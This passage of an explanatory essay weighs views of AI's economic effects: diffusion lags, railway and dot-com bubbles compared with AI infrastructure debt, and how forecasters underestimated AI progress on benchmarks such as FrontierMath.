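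AI agents raise a more serious difficulty for the comparison, because no motor could redesign a factory. An agent can rewrite a company's software, move its records into a new system and draft new procedures, which is a good part of what the ten workers in the example were doing. How much time this would save depends on how much of the work has to move at human speed:

$$T' = T\left(h + \frac{1-h}{s}\right)$$

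$T$ is how long the reorganisation takes without agents, and $T'$ is how long it takes with them. $h$ is the share of the work that only people can do, such as negotiating, getting approval and learning new jobs, and agents do the rest $s$ times as fast as people would. If only people can do half the work in a 24-month reorganisation, and agents are ten times as fast at the rest, it takes about 13 months. Even infinitely fast agents would only cut it to 12 months. If only people can do a fifth of the work, the same agents cut it to less than seven months. Much of the dispute between the slow view and its critics is about the size of $h$, which nobody has measured for a typical company.

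There is some evidence on both sides. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter described this as part of mounting evidence that agents can work almost alone on certain tasks for very long periods. It also noted that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines. Somebody had to specify in detail what the agents should build, and for a company reorganising itself, agreeing on such a specification may be most of the work.

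Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Reorganising a hospital is also open-ended, because it may take years to find out whether it worked. This reply holds only while the gap lasts, and the researchers plan to repeat the test as models improve.

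*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, goes further. It suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that superintelligent AI would bring changes too great for the comparison to hold. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that if human and organisational change sets the pace, a far more capable AI system would not remove the main limit. This is convincing for a trial that has to follow patients for five years, but less so for limits that exist because people don't yet trust AI's work, since much better AI would probably earn more trust.

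Critics also argue that each major technology has spread faster than the last. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. This trend makes it very unlikely that AI will take forty years to reach most countries.

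But those data measure when a technology arrives in a country, and the factory delay came mostly after arrival. The time from arrival to large productivity gains may not have shortened. Electricity took about forty years, from the first power stations in 1881 to the early 1920s. Computers took about 25 years counting from the microprocessor, as David did, but 44 counting from the first commercial American computer in 1951. There are only two cases, and whether the delay shrank or grew between them depends on the starting date chosen.

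The slow view also leaves out misuse. Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary action by governments, even though he accepts that its economic effects will be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with him about the action but concede that the limits on how fast organizations adopt AI don't protect anyone from its misuse. A criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without retraining staff, redesigning jobs or satisfying a regulator, but the hospital has to do these things to use AI to defend itself.

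## The view that the technology is real and many investors will lose money

Interest on debt is due every year, so a technology that takes decades to change the economy can ruin its early investors. People who compare AI to the railways expect it to be useful but think many of its investors will lose money. TEBI's *AI and stock returns*, an article for private investors, starts from forecasts that AI will make America substantially richer by 2050 and warns that this is "not the same thing as making American shareholders richer".

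Supporters of this view can agree with AI's keenest promoters about what AI will do. They disagree about who will get paid for it.

### Why useful inventions lose money

An investment is worth making if it returns more than the money costs to raise. Business students learn to calculate the return, $i$, from an equation like this one:

$$K = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{R_t - C_t}{(1+i)^t}$$

Here $K$ is the cost of building, $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the revenue and running costs in year $t$, and $T$ is the number of years the project lasts. Suppose a railway costs $100 million and is forecast to earn $12 million a year after running costs for 20 years, a return of about 10%. If it earns $8 million a year instead, a third less than forecast, the return falls by about half, to 5%.

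Randall Morck, an economist at the University of Alberta, points out in *Kindleberger Cycles* (2021) that students get nearly all these numbers from their teachers, while someone financing a new technology has to guess them. He thinks investors deal with this by copying people who seem to know what they are doing. When a few early investments do well, other investors copy them, and the new money pushes prices up, which looks like more success.

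Rivals also build at the same time. Suppose four companies each consider spending $300 million on a market worth $1 billion to the winner. If each company puts its chances of winning at one in three, its expected earnings are $333 million, which is more than the cost, so it builds. But only one can win, so together they spend $1.2 billion to earn $1 billion. Their investors lose $200 million in total, even though the market was as large as everyone expected.

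Borrowing makes a slow start more dangerous. A railway that raised $100 million by selling shares can skip the dividend in a bad year. If it had instead raised $75 million of that from bonds at 7%, it would owe $5.25 million in interest every year. In a year when it earned only $4 million, it would default, although it might have become very profitable ten years later.

Competition then passes much of the gain to users. Once two companies have laid track between the same cities, neither can get its money back by tearing it up. If a train costs $1,000 to run and has to bring in $2,000 to pay for the track as well, each company would still rather run it for $1,100 than leave it idle. Farmers and shopkeepers get cheap transport, while shareholders lose money on the track. Deutsche Bank warned in October 2025 that investment in AI might likewise benefit consumers more than producers, according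 to Longport's *The lessons from the "AI frenzy"*.

### Britain in the 1840s

Trains carried people and goods faster and more cheaply than coaches and canals, which made railway shares easy to sell. The index of British railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, according to the news site Advance, and railway investment peaked at about 7% of national income.

Buyers usually put down a deposit on each share, often 10%, and had to pay the rest when the company asked for it. At 10%, an investor with £100 could take on £1,000 of shares and a debt of £900. This suited people who planned to sell within weeks, but the companies had to collect most of their building money later.

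Between 1844 and 1847 Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line, more than four times the length of the network in 1843. Costs then ran over budget, revenue fell short of expectations and credit tightened, while shareholders still had to pay companies the rest of the price of their shares. From a level of 100 in 1843, the share index rose to 200 in 1845 and fell to about 70 by the end of the decade, 65% below its peak. Even people who bought before the boom and held on were down about 30%, not counting dividends.

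Companies built only about two-thirds of the approved railway lines. The network still grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to about 6,000 in 1850, and the trains kept running after many of the original owners had gone. The losses did not put investors off for long. Britain had another railway bubble in the 1860s, according to The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts*.

### Jay Cooke and the panic of 1873

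American railroads relied much more on debt. In *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression*, Liaquat Ahamed (2026) tells their story as a warning about AI. Ahamed, a historian and former investment manager, has a new book about the panic, so he benefits from interest in the comparison.

According to Ahamed, the American railway network doubled from 35,000 miles in 1865 to 70,000 in 1872. Construction spending averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s. At its peak in the early 1870s, construction cost $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of GDP. Stock markets were small, so the companies raised more than three-quarters of the money by selling bonds.

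Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had sold $2 billion of government bonds during the Civil War. He now promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a planned line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the west coast. But many new railroad lines duplicated existing ones or crossed thinly populated states. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

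Cooke also lost his foreign buyers. Europeans had long bought American railroad bonds, but the Franco-Prussian War, which began in 1870, disrupted European markets for two years. The Rothschilds, who ran the world's largest bank, would only handle railroad bonds if the US government guaranteed them, which Congress would never have approved. By the beginning of 1873 Cooke had raised just $14 million, and the Northern Pacific had laid less than a third of its track. He started lending the railroad his own bank's money, which depositors could withdraw on any day but the railroad might take decades to earn back.

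On 18 September 1873 the largest New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed. The stock exchange suspended trading for ten days. Within two years a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost stopped. Railroads were still as useful as they had been before the crisis, but they could no longer find lenders.

The panic set the network back about five years. Two smaller booms followed, in 1881 and 1893, and both ended in busts. The Northern Pacific opened in 1883, ten years after Cooke's bank failed. Ahamed credits the railroads with driving American growth for half a century.

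### The internet and fibre-optic cable

The best-known failures of the dot-com boom were shopping websites such as Pets.com and the grocery delivery company Webvan. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* notes that the ideas behind these companies later proved right, and that most of the real investment was elsewhere. Much of it went to telecommunications companies laying fibre-optic cable for an expected flood of internet traffic.

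They badly misjudged how fast traffic was growing. Industry executives repeated a claim that it was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Engineers were also learning to send many colours of light down one fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground.

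The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by 78% from March 2000 to October 2002. The telecommunications companies Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. FA Magazine (2025) points out that nobody dug up the fibre-optic cables afterwards. They became part of the modern internet after a painful delay, largely under new owners.

### What the losses pay for

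The economist Carlota Perez thinks such crashes are a normal part of how a major technology spreads. She divides each technological revolution into two phases. In the installation phase, investors put large sums into the new technology and build infrastructure well ahead of demand. In the deployment phase, companies find the best uses for it and spread them through the economy. A financial crash usually comes between the two.

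According to Advisor Perspectives (2025), Perez dates the Industrial Revolution from 1771 to 1829 and the age of steam and railways from then until 1873. In her account, the age of steel and electricity began in 1875, the age of cars and mass production in 1908, and the information age in 1971.

Her scheme resembles Gartner's hype cycle, but it describes investment across the whole economy over about half a century rather than expectations for one product. It places Britain's crash in the 1840s between the two phases, as expected, but Cooke's failure at the very end of the railway age. The technology was more than forty years old by then, so investors can evidently lose money in a mature technology too.

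Perez's scheme doesn't clearly predict a crash for AI. If AI is a new revolution, a crash should be on the way. But Perez has argued that AI belongs to the information age, which had its crash in 2000. The scheme rests on only five revolutions, all dated with hindsight, so it is hard to tell from the pattern alone which reading is right.

Morck makes the stronger claim that manias do some good. A company's research typically earns the company 10% to 15% a year but earns the economy 40% to 85%, because other companies use the ideas. Companies that care only about their own profit therefore spend much less on innovation than would be good for everyone. Suppose a project returns 8% to its owners and 50% to the whole economy, while investors could get 12% elsewhere for the same risk. A careful investor would turn the project down, but in a mania it gets funded anyway, and everyone else gains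 far more than the investors lose. Morck notes that after the crash of 1929, investors in electric power had lost their wealth, but the power grids remained.

Morck also suggests that countries whose stock markets allow manias may outgrow countries whose markets don't. This is the weaker part of the argument, since rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways. The 40% to 85% figure is also an estimate for research. Building a third railroad between the same two towns produces no new knowledge, yet investors in a mania will fund it as readily as a laboratory. Investors also don't bear all the costs of a crash, and Morck accepts that crashes do the most damage when they follow a large expansion of credit.

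For AI, the argument is strongest for research spending, because other companies can build on new methods. It is weaker for data centres. Railway track and cable last for decades, but much of the money in a data centre goes on chips, which age quickly. An AI bust in the next few years would leave behind buildings, power connections and a lot of knowledge, but the chips might be out of date before anyone found a use for them.

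### Three counts of past busts

Individual stories are easy to pick to suit an argument, so several researchers have counted how often such booms fail.

Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the share prices of the companies that launched them in 73% of cases. The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, that drew more public attention at launch, or that become more valuable as other products are developed around them, and generative AI fits all three descriptions.

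The study also found that the companies' shares beat the market between the beginning and the end of the bubble. Investors as a group could still lose money, because the companies raised new money during the bubble, when their shares were expensive, and raised more of it when the bubble was larger. Suppose a company sells 1 million shares at $100 before the boom and 2 million at $250 near the top, and the price ends at $150. The share price is up 50%, but investors as a group have put in $600 million for shares now worth $450 million, a loss of 25%.

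*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports William Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He counted only booms in technologies that needed a buildout, which makes his study closer to the case of AI data centres, and found about 200. Three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The article appeared in Exponential View, a newsletter whose publisher also sells an AI briefing to professional investors, so the count helps to advertise a product.

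Deutsche Bank published a study of 19 technologies in late 2026, from the railways to semiconductors. Its analysts looked for five warning signs in the stock market. According to a report on the Chinese financial site 中金在线's *AI股大幅回撤逼近？* (2026), three of them now apply to AI:

- Shares in the leading companies have doubled in two years.
- Those shares have beaten the rest of the market by at least 50% over the same period.
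- Share prices are unusually high compared with companies' average earnings over the past ten years. This ratio is more than 1.5 times its own 20-year average.

Two other signs are missing. The biggest AI companies have not pulled 25% ahead of the smaller ones in two years, and the number of leading AI companies on the stock market has not doubled in three years. In past cycles with three signs, the median fall from peak to trough was 67%. That median must come from few cases, since the whole study covers only 19. Werther (2026), in *Achtung*, quotes the analysts as saying that history doesn't necessarily point to an immediate slump.

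The analysts also found that leading shares in past information technologies stopped outperforming the market about 5.4 years after launch, and lost half of their lead between the fifth and tenth years. AI shares would reach the 5.4-year mark in spring 2028 if the count starts from the release of ChatGPT.

Deutsche Bank earns money when clients trade, whether prices rise or fall. A few days before news of the study appeared, EconoTimes' *Deutsche Bank Sees S&P 500 at 9,000 by 2027* (2026) reported that the bank expected the main American share index to reach 9,000 and companies' earnings to grow by 19% in 2027. Meanwhile, its credit team was advising clients to hold less debt from chipmakers and data centres. The positions are compatible, because lenders can lose money on AI while the wider market rises, but together they appeal to both optimists and pessimists.

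Predicting when a boom will end has been much harder than predicting that it will end. BCA Research, which sells investment advice, examined several past investment booms in *When Capex Booms Turn Into Busts* (2025) and found that all of them had ended in busts. In November 2025 the firm expected the AI boom to end within 6 to 12 months. AI shares fell within that period, but spending on data centres was still growing at its end.

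Technology shares have done better over long periods. According to a summary by Cambridge Judge Business School, the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* calculates that American technology shares returned 14.1% a year over 29 years, against 10.0% for the whole market. At those rates, $100 grows to about $4,600 in technology and $1,600 in the market. Even people who bought technology shares in March 2000, at the top of the dot-com boom, are now ahead. The bank UBS, which manages money for investors, issued the yearbook in partnership with academics.

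These figures support holding shares across a sector for a very long time, but they don't apply to somebody who held only WorldCom. They end at a time when AI shares were high, so a large fall in those shares would reduce them. For the stock market as a whole, the asset manager Ninety One (2026) found that returns over complete technological transitions were close to the long-run average, with higher returns in the early years and lower returns in the later ones.

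### AI spending, debt and share prices at the end of 2026

Ahamed puts spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years, or 2% to 3% of GDP. That share is about the average for American railroads in the 1870s and 1880s, and about half of their peak. According to Deutsche Bank, AI companies make up about 30% of the value of the 100 largest American companies, down from 37% in 2025, while railroads once made up nearly 80%.

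Much of the AI spending is still to come. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) gives the Bank's figure as just over $4 trillion. Neither total is a forecast of losses. Bloomberg's includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, and the Bank's adds SpaceX and the companies' existing debts and guarantees.

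The largest technology companies can pay for much of this from the profits of their other businesses, which Cooke's railroad couldn't do, but they are borrowing more each year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) expected about half of the spending on AI infrastructure to come from outside money, mostly debt. Oral's *İngiltere Merkez Bankası’ndan AI ve borç uyarısı* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Bank estimated that the debt financing AI investment worldwide had doubled in a year to $450 billion. In November the Bank estimated that the big cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) adds that, with chipmakers and data-centre operators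 included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when suppliers fund their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company and the company spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though none of the money came from people who use AI. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer.

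Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its operating loss was $567 million, about 3% of revenue, so customers were paying nearly all of its running costs. But Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year. If revenue tripled and then stopped growing, the commitments would still equal more than four years of revenue.

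Technology shares had been falling since mid-October, according to *Tech-Aktien im Fokus* (2026). The PHLX index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value in October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The falls in the historical counts were much larger. To match Gildea's median of 58%, the index would have to fall another 44% from its end-of-November level. Deutsche Bank expected the sell-off to end soon, because technology shares had reached their lowest point six to eight weeks after earlier shocks.

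The Bank of England was less relaxed. Even after the fall, it thought share prices looked too high on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected, according to now財經's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026). Deutsche Bank's analysts found that recessions or credit shortages caused most past shake-outs, and they consider both unlikely soon, but the Bank of England reported that risks had grown in recent months as borrowing costs rose and the conflict in the Middle East continued. Ahamed compares that conflict to the war of 1870 because it may reduce the Gulf money that AI companies were counting on.

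### Whether revenue can keep up with the building

Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, states flatly that the AI data-centre bubble will pop. Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, gives four reasons:

1. Customers won't pay enough to recover the $5 trillion that companies plan to spend on data centres by 2030, especially with Chinese competitors cutting prices. The cost of running the models is meanwhile rising faster than revenue.
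2. Companies will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years.
3. Shortages of workers, materials and grid connections will make it impossible to build the data centres in time.
4. Making models bigger brings smaller and smaller improvements, so they will go on making errors and nobody will be able to trust them with important work.

Storm's prediction about borrowing has held up best. His fourth reason has held up worst, because models improved a great deal in the year after he wrote. He also lists code generation among the specialised tools that deserve investment, but the coding agents programmers now use run on the same general models he expects to fail. His third reason partly undermines his first, because companies that can't build the data centres can't flood the market with computing power, though they might still lose what they had spent on half-finished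 sites.

Warren and Gildea dispute his claim about revenue. They estimate that AI infrastructure brings in 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. They think AI resembles past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies that do only AI, and outside money pays for much of the building. But companies in past busts built before they had paying customers, and Warren and Gildea think AI companies have not done so thus far.

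The estimate depends on how long the chips last. Suppose a group of data centres costs $100 million a year, including $60 million a year for chips whose cost is spread over six years. Revenue of $143 million covers this. If the chips are worthless after three years, as Storm fears, they cost $120 million a year and the total rises to $160 million, so the same revenue covers only 89% of it. The estimate also depends on where the revenue comes from. An AI company that rents computing power with its investors' money counts as a paying customer, but it will stop paying if the investors stop funding it.

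Even if the estimate is right, it describes only the data centres already running. Warren and Gildea calculate that revenue has to grow by 64% a year to cover those that companies have committed to for the next two years. If "cover" means that revenue just equals cost at the end of that time, the growth rate implies how fast costs will rise:

$$1.43 \times 1.64^2 \approx 3.8$$

The yearly cost of data centres would be about 3.8 times today's. (If Warren and Gildea mean that revenue should stay at 143% of costs, then costs would rise by a factor of 2.7.) Taking the first meaning, and assuming that companies build everything they have committed to, the outcome varies a great deal with revenue growth:

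| Revenue growth per year | Revenue after two years, as a share of cost |
|---|---|
| 20% | 54% |
| 40% | 73% |
| 64% | 100% |
| 80% | 120% |
| 100% | 149% |

Growth of 40% a year would be very fast in almost any other industry, but here it would leave more than a quarter of the costs uncovered. AI companies could therefore have many more customers than they do today and still lose enough money to alarm their lenders. However, Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and if demand for computing power grew at even a small fraction of that rate, the data centres would pay for themselves.

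Companies can also cancel orders for chips they haven't yet received. This would lower the growth they need, but it would pass part of the loss to the chipmakers, which have been expanding to meet those orders, and to everyone who bought chip shares assuming the orders were firm.

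## The view that AI has been underestimated

Hardly anyone expected AI companies' revenue to grow as fast as it did in 2025 and 2026. Some writers think most other public forecasts of AI since about 2020 have also been too low, and that "hype" is therefore the wrong word for this period.

An early example is a 2021 contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Professional forecasters predicted how well the best AI would do a year later on two tests for language models. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected a score of 12.7%, and the best model got about 50%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, they expected 57%, and the best model got 68%, a score they had thought extremely unlikely.

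### Eighteen months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has made the most detailed case for this view. In March 2025 he argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work, had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, he checked his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened and concluded that he had been too cautious (Todd 2026).

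Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd reckons that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

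Some of the forecasts come from a panel called LEAP, which Todd joined in August 2025. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes it as a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The table includes scores on two tests, FrontierMath for mathematics and LiveCodeBench Pro for programming. It also includes the "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR. A time horizon of three hours at 80% reliability means that AI succeeds four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

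| Quantity | Who made the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
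| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | More than 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come |

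Todd's forecasts for the two tests were already well above most other people's. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an unusually fast path to superhuman AI. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Its revenue figure was still far too low.

The researchers' forecast for mathematics looks like the worst miss. The survey's example of a famous open problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One of them concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it in September 2026, 28 years before the researchers' median date, though formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. Eric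 Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts were too low. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that the pace would fall back about halfway to the old trend, but it didn't. He also misread small gains on hard tests. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in half a year. A forecaster who adds two points every half-year expects 12% after two and a half years, but if the score keeps doubling it reaches 64%. (It must slow down as it nears 100%.)

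Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue. His median forecast for the leading AI companies was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

People who followed AI closely often predicted test scores well, so it is an exaggeration to say that almost everyone underestimated AI. At the start of 2025, 421 readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, submitted forecasts. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares their median forecasts with the results. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of the year, and the actual score was 40.7%.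 They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on a programming test. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Some optimists expected too much of AI. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had thought there was a reasonable case that AI would manage eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. He found that the length of task AI could complete half the time was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical average of about 210 days but not a sudden jump. One set of expert forecasts held up well over a longer period. Six years after a survey of 352 AI scientists, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged their forecasts for 32 milestones "just right" overall.

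The errors in Todd's table are also less independent than they look. The same few models set the records in mathematics and programming and earned most of the revenue, so one surprise about how fast those models improved could account for nearly all the misses. These errors are good evidence that forecasters misjudged 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence of a lasting tendency to underestimate AI.

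### FrontierMath

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024 because leading models scored so well on older mathematics tests that the scores no longer separated them. More than 60 mathematicians wrote new, unpublished problems, so a model could not have memorised the answers. The leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

The original FrontierMath problems fall into three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 is about as hard as a difficult undergraduate course or an international school olympiad, Tier 2 is for advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of early doctoral research. In 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent up to several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question with a single answer that a computer could check. According to henry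 (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch warned that AI might not solve some of these problems for decades.

*FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the best model had scored 6.3% on Tier 4 and that most leading models had scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems, or 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. Astra also solved the only problem in the tier that no AI had solved before, and Epoch now calls the tier saturated.

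Part of this rise comes from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch fixed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven in June 2026. A model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. But even if GPT-5 Pro had answered all 12 corrected problems correctly and been marked wrong, its corrected score would be only 18 out of 41, or 44%, so most of the improvement was real.

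Another reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to some of the problems that other companies lack. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know the details of this arrangement. However, Anthropic's model came within three problems of Astra without such access.

Only a model's final answer counts toward its score. The model writes and runs programs while it works, then submits a short program that returns its answer. It gets the point even if it guessed a pattern from numerical experiments and could not have proved it. Jay Pantone, the Marquette University mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that AI systems had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

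Other tests check the proofs themselves. In October 2026, thirty expert reviewers graded AI solutions to ten problems for First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Astra solved seven problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a system built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The reviewers thought only four of Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work.

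AI does much worse on problems that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems from a list inspired by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and gave five AI systems $300 of computing for each problem. They wanted to avoid the bias in company announcements, which report successes but not how many problems a model tried and failed to solve. Astra solved two, and the others solved none. Still, solving two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve is remarkable for one model working alone on a fixed budget.

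### Earlier promises that failed

Anyone who started following AI before 2020 had good reason to distrust forecasts about it. In 1958 the American researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline, and in 1985 machines still could not do all the work people can.

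In the 1970s some funders of AI research lost patience. The British government stopped funding AI research at most universities after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report in 1973. In the United States the defence research agency DARPA cut projects that had no clear military use. Writers often call this the first "AI winter", a period when funding and interest fall sharply. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the label in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023), arguing that the number of people working on AI grew steadily through the decade despite the cuts.

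In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024), Haigh places the real winter in the late 1980s, after a boom in expert systems that he describes as a bubble of hype. Expert systems sometimes worked well. For example, XCON checked customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which thought the system saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. But specialists had to put their knowledge into thousands of written rules, programmers had to keep revising them, and the systems failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Around 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many of these systems collapsed, because cheaper ordinary machines could do the same job.

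Voice assistants are a more recent disappointment. Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and both companies presented them as a new way to use computers. Owners mostly used them to play music, set timers and check the weather. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that Amazon's devices business, which includes Alexa, had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Much like the microwave oven, voice assistants were widely adopted but used for a few simple tasks.

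These failures help explain why so many forecasters were too cautious after 2020. They remembered that promises about AI usually came to nothing, and expecting this had been sensible for sixty years. But early forecasters such as Simon and Newell had no standard tests and only a few programs, so they could not plot a decade of scores and extend the line. Forecasters can now do this, and the 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey came close on several tests largely because many of them did. The old record is little help in predicting a trend that someone can measure, but it is still useful for judging claims that nobody has found a way to measure, such as when a machine will be able to do any human job.

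### Driverless cars

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. In 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said his company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time. Waymo, which began as Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in 2020, but only in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

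People who dismissed driverless taxis as a fantasy in 2021 were also wrong. By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on the streets of several American cities, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

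Waymo's cars still make strange mistakes. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The service is also still small compared with Uber, which was already arranging about 33 million trips a day, including deliveries, at the end of 2024.

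The delay came largely from the safety standard a car has to meet. A model that solves 97.6% of research problems in mathematics is impressive, because a mathematician can discard the failures. If Waymo's cars completed only 97.6% of their rides safely, about 12,000 rides would go wrong every week. Engineers had cars that handled most roads in the early 2010s and spent the next decade on rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. A forecast based on the early demonstrations would have been roughly right about what the cars could do, but would have predicted paid rides years too early.

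### From test scores to the economy

It is unclear whether AI's progress in most work will resemble its progress in mathematics or in driving. Tests favour tasks that a computer can mark, and companies can train models on such tasks by letting them try repeatedly and rewarding right answers. Forecasts based on test scores may therefore be accurate for those tasks but too high for others.

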